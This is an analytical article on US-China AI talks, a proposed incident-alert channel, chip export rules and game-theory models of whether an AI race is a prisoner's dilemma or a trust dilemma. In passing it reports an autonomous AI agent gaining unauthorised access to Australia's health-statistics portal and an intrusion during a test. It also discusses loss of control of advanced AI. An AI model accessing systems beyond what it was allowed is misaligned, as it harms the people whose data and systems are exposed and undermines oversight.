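Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before sending warnings, both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, he said. He thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The agent that entered Australia's health-statistics portal would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since patients' confidential data stayed safe. A low threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more false alarms and more disclosures that a government would rather avoid.

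Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during research. A government has good reason to report an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack. But a government that had launched an attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. The recipient would need evidence, such as technical records from the company concerned, and these might reveal what the model can do or which software flaws it exploited. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

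Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow later supplemented that hotline with other agreements. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war, and in 1987 they agreed to set up staffed centres for exchanging notifications. Washington and Beijing have announced neither a defined trigger for notifications about AI nor a staffed centre to handle them. They also have a poor record of using their existing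 lines. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence chiefs, and China declined.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, proposes shared terms for describing risks and agreed levels of response instead of a fixed red line. A minor intrusion might then lead to a notice between technical staff, while a threat to nuclear command would go straight to the leaders, as Sisson recommends. Officials would use the channel often enough to learn how it works, whereas a channel reserved for catastrophes might go untested until one happened. But agreed levels of response would not forbid anything, so they would help with accidents more than with a race.

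### Chip restrictions and the refusal to slow down

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on advanced AI chips, which companies need to train and run frontier models. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but those companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new interim rule restricts this remote access. It also tightens scrutiny of chip exports to several countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's less advanced H200 chip under licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own.

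China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. At the end of November, China announced export controls on certain robots, their key components and related software, to take effect on 29 December. Restrictions on selected AI products may follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site.

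Bessent sees no conflict between the chip rule and the talks. He said in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) that the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories to keep their lead, and that "there's no turning back on this". Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. The two remarks are consistent only if he meant rules that each country makes for itself.

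China has asked for more cooperation on safety, but it has not offered to slow down either. Guo described the dialogue with Washington as an important way to promote AI's development for the benefit of people everywhere. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said neither side is likely to give way because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still values the talks, because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

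The incident channel can still be useful despite the chip rule, since rivals can compete over a technology and still warn each other of accidents, as Washington and Moscow did. But the rule exposes a weakness in the arrangement, because the department that leads the AI talks for the United States, the Treasury, helped write the restrictions China most resents. Mint reports that it wrote them with the National Security Council. The AI dialogue also takes place within the trade consultations, so a trade dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

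Trump and Xi may meet again before then. G20 leaders will gather near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The German article lists AI regulation among the topics for the two presidents, but it relies on a second-hand report.

### What each side has promised

Both governments have promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, continue the AI dialogue and create the incident channel. These are political commitments, so either government could abandon them without breaking a treaty. They might not survive a change of US president. The Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's term, and Trump has about two years left in office.

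The published commitments do not require either government to report any particular incident or answer an alert. They also do not require tests before a model's release or give foreign inspectors access to laboratories. It is unclear whether either side could verify the other's promises about military AI. Both remain free to train models as large as their chips allow.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested a more modest goal for the November round. He told VOA that the two governments should start by discussing how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what each can do at home to reduce them. This discussion would be useful even without a treaty, because a government that learns of a danger in its own laboratories has reason to deal with it whatever its rival does.

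## Is the AI race between states a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if states value winning more than they fear the catastrophe that racing might cause. If they think a catastrophe is likely enough or bad enough, the race becomes a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe, so game theory can't determine which game the United States and China are playing. But it can show how bad a catastrophe would have to be, at a given level of risk, before racing stopped being the best choice.

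### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that those who have superintelligence will "wield complete dominance" over those who don't. He thinks a safety treaty is a fanciful hope. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes at length his argument that governments worried enough to want a treaty would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would have an incentive to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other might do so first. That incentive would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear could also arise in a trust dilemma, where inspections might ease it.

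Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject Aschenbrenner's conclusion but set out the argument in four premises:

- Companies or states can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at all intellectual tasks.
- Whoever controls AGI while others don't will have a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on them.
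- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

Even if all four are true, racing may not be a dominant strategy. It is easy to see why a state should race if its rival does, because a state that stays out still faces much of the danger and probably loses as well. It is less clear whether a state would still want to race if it could trust its rival to hold back.

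Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, use a formula to determine whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first. The first country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Any acceleration also reduces each country's payoff by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war.

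A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*. If the gain is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The report's title is therefore more definite than its result, which depends on these values. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if *c* is below 2.4.

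### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In the RAND model, one racing country causes the whole cost *c* and a second adds nothing to it, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.

The following example uses invented numbers and includes that extra risk. Winning alone is worth 1 to a state, equal standing 0.5 and losing 0. A catastrophe gives each state a payoff of −*C*. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both states hold back, 15% if one races and 25% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins and two racers end up equal. The table gives state A's expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. State B faces the same choices.

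| State A's expected payoff | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.375 − 0.25*C* |

If B holds back, A gains by racing when 0.85 − 0.15*C* > 0.5, that is, when *C* is below 2.33. If B races, A gains by racing too when 0.375 − 0.25*C* > −0.15*C*, that is, when *C* is below 3.75.

When *C* is below 2.33, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is above 3.75, holding back is best even against a rival that races. Between those values, the game is a trust dilemma. At a *C* of 3, for example, A gets 0.5 from mutual restraint and 0.4 from racing alone, but if B races, A loses less by racing (−0.375) than by holding back (−0.45). So A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 43% chance that B will too.

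A *C* of 3.75 means that the drop from losing to catastrophe is 3.75 times the drop from winning to losing. Many people would put human extinction well above that. But the thresholds depend heavily on the assumed risks. If a lone racer ran a 5% risk instead of 15%, racing alone would be worthwhile until *C* reached 9.

The type of game also depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it added none, racing would always be the best reply to racing, as in the RAND model. If two racers together created a 40% risk, the game would be chicken for any *C* between 1.2 and 2.33, because each state would want to race only if the other held back. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic, partly because their model leaves out this extra danger.

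### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

The example assumes that the two states start level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also considers a race with a leader and a laggard. Its model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes all. *C* is again the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. Uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict which state will win.

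A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 15% is a reasonable guess, but such surveys cover advanced AI in general and don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing.

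The model produces four "worlds". With a winner who takes all (*W* = 1) and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the paper's formulas give these approximate ranges for *C*:

| World | What the states do | Level states (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
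| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Subversion, the most surprising case, the laggard races while the leader pauses. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it considers that worth the risk. The leader could restore its 88% by racing too, but the chance of catastrophe would then rise from about 6% to 15%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races, so it pauses.

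A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, racing stops being the dominant strategy for evenly matched states at 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect, because a state that cuts corners is then less confident of winning.

However, the cautious choice is closer to very careful development than to a real pause, because in the formulas one state always wins, even if both choose caution. A moratorium would deny the leader its likely victory, so a leader might be less willing to accept one than the model suggests.

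Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Most of their evidence of government action dates from 2023 and 2024, before the AI summits shifted their emphasis from catastrophic risk to wider access. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Most of the seven work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the university's Chair Ethics and AI, is more cautious and treats whether the conditions for a moratorium exist today as a separate question.

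### Would racing endanger the winner?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing but argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack a rival's project before it was finished. If the developer lost control of the system, it would face a threat that no army could stop. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to escape democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma.

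All three dangers apply even to a state that races alone. This matters because people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma already agree that a mutual race is bad. But the dangers must also be large enough to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman show that a bigger prize brings bigger dangers, but not that the dangers outweigh the prize, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

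*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a test for when the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. This happens when *q*, the chance that the winner loses control, exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how much better winning is than the present situation and *D* is how much worse a catastrophe is. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

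The formula correctly leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because a state whose rival holds back isn't in danger of losing. But the fear of losing still makes trust harder. In the worked example with a *C* of 3, a state should hold back if it is at least 43% confident that its rival will too. If losing were worth −1 instead of 0, it would need to be 90% confident. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but the state would race unless it had very strong evidence that its rival would hold back.

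Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by changing its payoffs in steps. At the start, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not dominate. Even then, racing never does worse than restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, arguing that cooperation would reduce the dangers and might ease military tensions. Supporters of racing doubt that cooperation would work that well, so they have little reason to accept this increase.

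*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a RAND model of a more hostile relationship, in which the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding breakthrough weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse. Adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

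In these models, a large enough shared danger can generally make restraint rational. Each model produces this result by adding a shared danger to a simple two-player game, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the real race.

### Would the winner take all?

According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it prevented nuclear retaliation and brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual gains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle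 to overcome.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that developing very advanced AI first is enough for a state to dominate its rivals. It might dominate a rival with today's systems, but not one that is only a step behind. The rival could catch up by training its own models on the leader's outputs or by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of security, they put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out the most capable states. An army also needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and better software does not immediately provide the factories to build them.

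The main counterargument is that AI might speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a rapid change would also make loss of control more likely, and that no state would have the advantage if control were lost. They don't consider any of these points conclusive.

The size of the prize strongly affects the game. If winning were worth 0.7 in the worked example instead of 1, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a *C* of 0.63 instead of 2.33. However, governments act on what they believe, so a state that wrongly expects a decisive advantage has the same reason to race as one that is right.

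### Who is playing, and what do they know?

The models leave out the companies that do most of the development, which have their own reasons to talk about a race. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would hurt the United States in its race with China. Roussel and colleagues defend modelling only two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated, but they expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause. They also note that American governments face elections every four years, which favours short-term gains. A leader's interests may also differ from the public's. Katzke and Futerman fear a concentration of power that would harm citizens, but the people who held that power might welcome it.

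States also don't know the payoffs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two rivals could each believe they were ahead. A trailing state that thinks it is leading may take risks it would otherwise avoid, or be less willing to compromise.

The states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose that, in the worked example, A puts *C* at 1.5 and B puts it at 3. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but since A is racing, B races too. If B put *C* at 5, it would hold back and let A race alone. In both cases, the less worried state starts the race and the other's caution can't prevent it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks the same way, but acknowledge that different perceptions could change the result.

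Public statements reveal little about what the US and Chinese governments really think. Both endorsed the Bletchley declaration's warning of catastrophic harm, and Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race at all, because governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers moved between countries and many developers released their models openly. The Chinese government may want to keep up in AI generally without racing to superintelligence.

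This evidence matters most if the race is a trust dilemma, because an American government that wrongly expected China to race could then cause the race it feared.

### Can a lead pay for safety?

Supporters of racing have a good reply to some of these objections, which is that if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it should be a careful state with time to spare. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could spend part of a comfortable lead on safety, whereas two evenly matched states could not slow down without falling behind. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports him. In it, a clear leader pauses regardless of what the laggard does once *C* is above 1.4, but a state in an even race does so only once *C* is above 8.9.

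Faster AI development may also help safety research, because researchers need capable systems to study and could use them in their work. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between rivals more stable.

But the same lead that lets one state relax puts pressure on the other. In the Roussel model, a state that is level with its rival will join a pause once *C* is above 1.6, but a state that is clearly behind will join only once *C* is above 3.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Testing is also much less useful if competition prevents a developer from stopping when a test goes badly. More capable AI might help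 researchers solve technical problems faster, but it can't speed up democratic debate or negotiations between governments by the same amount.

A state can also gain a lead by slowing its rival, as the United States tries to do with its chip restrictions. The leader doesn't have to rush its own safety work to do this, though the rival may become less willing to trust it. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on safety. Bessent's remark that there is "no turning back" from keeping American laboratories ahead gives little sign that the US government plans to do so.

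### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the dispute is about facts. People disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if one state races and how much a second racer adds to that risk. They also disagree about whether a small lead can become dominance, how quickly a rival could copy the leader, and whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Better evidence could narrow these disagreements, although the clearest evidence about loss of control might come too late to help.

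The size of *C* depends partly on values, so two officials could accept every probability in the worked example and still give opposite advice. One who puts *C* at 2 would race even if the rival held back, while one who puts it at 4 would hold back even if the rival raced. The value they choose depends on how they compare extinction with life under a rival's domination, and on whether they count people in other countries and future generations. One reader suggested in a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* that a leader who hoped superintelligence would greatly extend human life, including the leader's own, might accept more risk.

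How bad it would be to lose the race depends on both facts and values. An American who fears Chinese domination is predicting how China would use its power and judging how bad that would be. Some people think the United States should win because they predict that a democracy would be less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman dispute this prediction because they expect a successful American project to undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

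## When do competitors cut back on safety?

Competitors cut back on safety when doing so makes them much more likely to win and they would hate to see the other side win. In all the race models that include hostility between rivals, less hostility means less danger. Information about a rival's progress can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the race is and whether the rivals can still respond to what they learn.

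In the games described so far, each state either raced or held back. In practice, developers can also choose how much safety to give up for speed.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the simplest model of this choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

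A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score, which is always enough to close the gap in capability if μ is below 1 but seldom enough if μ is 10.

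Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both then choose the same safety level *s* and have an even chance of winning. A team that lowers *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(2*e*). If μ is 2 and *e* is 1, both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

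If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks because they would otherwise lose. With the same values as before, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety level 2/3, so the risk is 33%.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the weaker team has no reason to overtake. Suppose the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would then also be roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than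 *e*. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

The formulas give these results for two teams:

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

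Knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its rival has to allow for the chance that one of them is far ahead, in which case a small cut in safety wouldn't change who wins. Once it learns that the rival is just behind, it knows that a small cut could decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that more information means more danger, but they also discuss an exception, shown in the last row of the table. When cutting corners is very effective and enmity is moderate, weak teams that know only their own capability take such large risks that it is safer for every team to know the others' capabilities too.

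More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the first row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. But if μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be capable enough to take full precautions.

### When a small lead decides the race

In the Armstrong model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *d* is 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

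A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because dropping a precaution then raises a state's chance of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the paper's main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When information is public, the danger comes from close rivals, who quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter more. When it is private, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, who respond much less to that change.

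Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force thought the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 instead sped up competition by revealing a real but narrow Soviet lead, and the United States hurried to put up its own satellite within four months.

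These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the paper gives only one for each combination of secrecy and gap. The missile case also doesn't fit the theory perfectly. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth.

Another change to the model, which matters more for AI, is to assume that the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each one's precautions remove only part of the danger. The Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test, so a developer can do damage without winning.

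### When safer technology makes states bolder

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows how sharing safety knowledge with a rival can backfire. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1.

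In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% each time a state uses it, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version immediately. With the example's other values, safety research that cut the risk per use from 21% to 16% would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

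Economists call this risk compensation. It happens only when states have been holding back their most powerful technology. Bitter enemies may already be using everything they have, in which case safer methods just reduce the danger. The model therefore implies, oddly, that sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between enemies than between milder rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make a technology much safer, or work on making a less powerful version safer. They are thinking of weapons, such as fully autonomous robots that armed forces have held back for fear of mistakes. Their warning applies less to AI models that companies already sell.

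The draft also contradicts the idea that a close race is always the most dangerous. A hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. A state that is far behind gives up, and a less hostile one waits. So if relations are bad, restrictions that leave a rival a little behind could be more dangerous than restrictions that don't work at all. That is a reason for caution about American chip controls, though the model can't show how far behind China would have to be before it gave up.

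### Penalties that help and penalties that hurt

The Anh Han of Teesside University and his colleagues have built evolutionary models of competition, starting with *To regulate or not* (2019). In these models, many teams race against each other and copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Unsafe teams move faster and are more likely to win the final prize, but they may suffer a setback or get caught.

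In a simplified version of the race, only the prize matters, unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast, and an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*. Two careful teams can each expect half a prize per race. Two unsafe teams get through 1.5 races in the same time but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so both would do better to be careful if *p* is above 33%. However, an unsafe team always beats a careful one. If half of a team's opponents are careful and half are unsafe, it averages a quarter of a prize by being careful and three-quarters of 1.5(1 − *p*) by being unsafe. Being careful is then the better choice only if *p* is above 78%.

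When the risk is between 33% and 78%, teams drift towards unsafe work even though they would all be better off being careful, so a penalty helps. Below 33%, fast work is better for the teams as a group, and a penalty slows it down. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes both effects in the full model, where penalties for all unsafe work reduce it in the dangerous range but suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. A regulator would need to know which case it faces, but it probably won't know early in a technology's development.

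*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests avoiding this by letting teams promise each other to work safely and punishing only those that break the promise. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe work in the dangerous range without holding back harmless work elsewhere. A treaty that binds only its members could work similarly if they can detect and punish violations.

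The worry about over-regulation also depends on whom an accident harms. In the simplified race, a setback harms only the team that caused it. If an accident also harmed other people, careful work would be better for society at risks well below 33%. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, adds that most such models assume a winner-takes-all race and leave out the social context.

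### What people do in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After at least five rounds, the race ended at a random time and the player in front won 100 points. A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with their share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

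The main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later analysis of the data found that people responded to their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

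The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. A player who plays unsafe once against a safe opponent wins the whole prize but, in the riskiest group, has a 10% chance of losing everything. Even with that risk, the player earns 99 points on average, 40 more than by always playing safe.

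The experiment also lasted only minutes, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. A government that feared a catastrophe for its own population might behave differently.

Role-playing exercises are closer to real politics but harder to learn from. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Based on 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But they relied on their own observations and had no comparison group, and the game's rules partly determine how dangerous a race can become. Military war games mostly study how leaders behave once a crisis has begun, so they provide little evidence about how much developers spend on safety in the years before a crisis.

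AI models would be cheaper than human players, but they aren't a good substitute yet. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race game. Models that could recall the rules often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers presented the same game differently.

### Which policies would make a race safer?

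The clearest recommendation is to reduce enmity. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, lower enmity never increases the risk. Enmity here means how much a competitor loses if a rival wins, so governments could reduce it without becoming friends, for example by promising to share the benefits of advanced AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* applies this idea to companies that agree in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In theory, such an agreement can produce complete safety and leave every company better off, if they make it before there is a clear leader. But the winner would have to keep the promise, and it would be hard to make a state with a decisive advantage do so.

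Having fewer competitors usually helps too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. If one firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

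When only a few firms are competing, tighter limits on computing power could delay AGI and still make it more dangerous when it arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources in this situation can make AI safer, because the firms can then put more into safety as well as speed.

The models conflict most over transparency. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a strong case for it. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of disaster appears only when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research lowers their profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both prefer slowing down if racing carries more than a 5%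 annual risk of disaster. But each may still be tempted to pull ahead. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

This result differs from the Armstrong model's because the two models describe different situations. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge how much they would gain by cutting back on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response discourages them from speeding up. Openness is therefore most useful if it starts early and continues throughout the race. A single disclosure near the end, when the rivals are almost level and a small lead would be decisive, could do harm.

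Even continuous openness could lead governments to cut back on safety, if all they can see is a rival doing so. Players in the online experiment could see each other's moves, and one unsafe choice tended to be followed by another.

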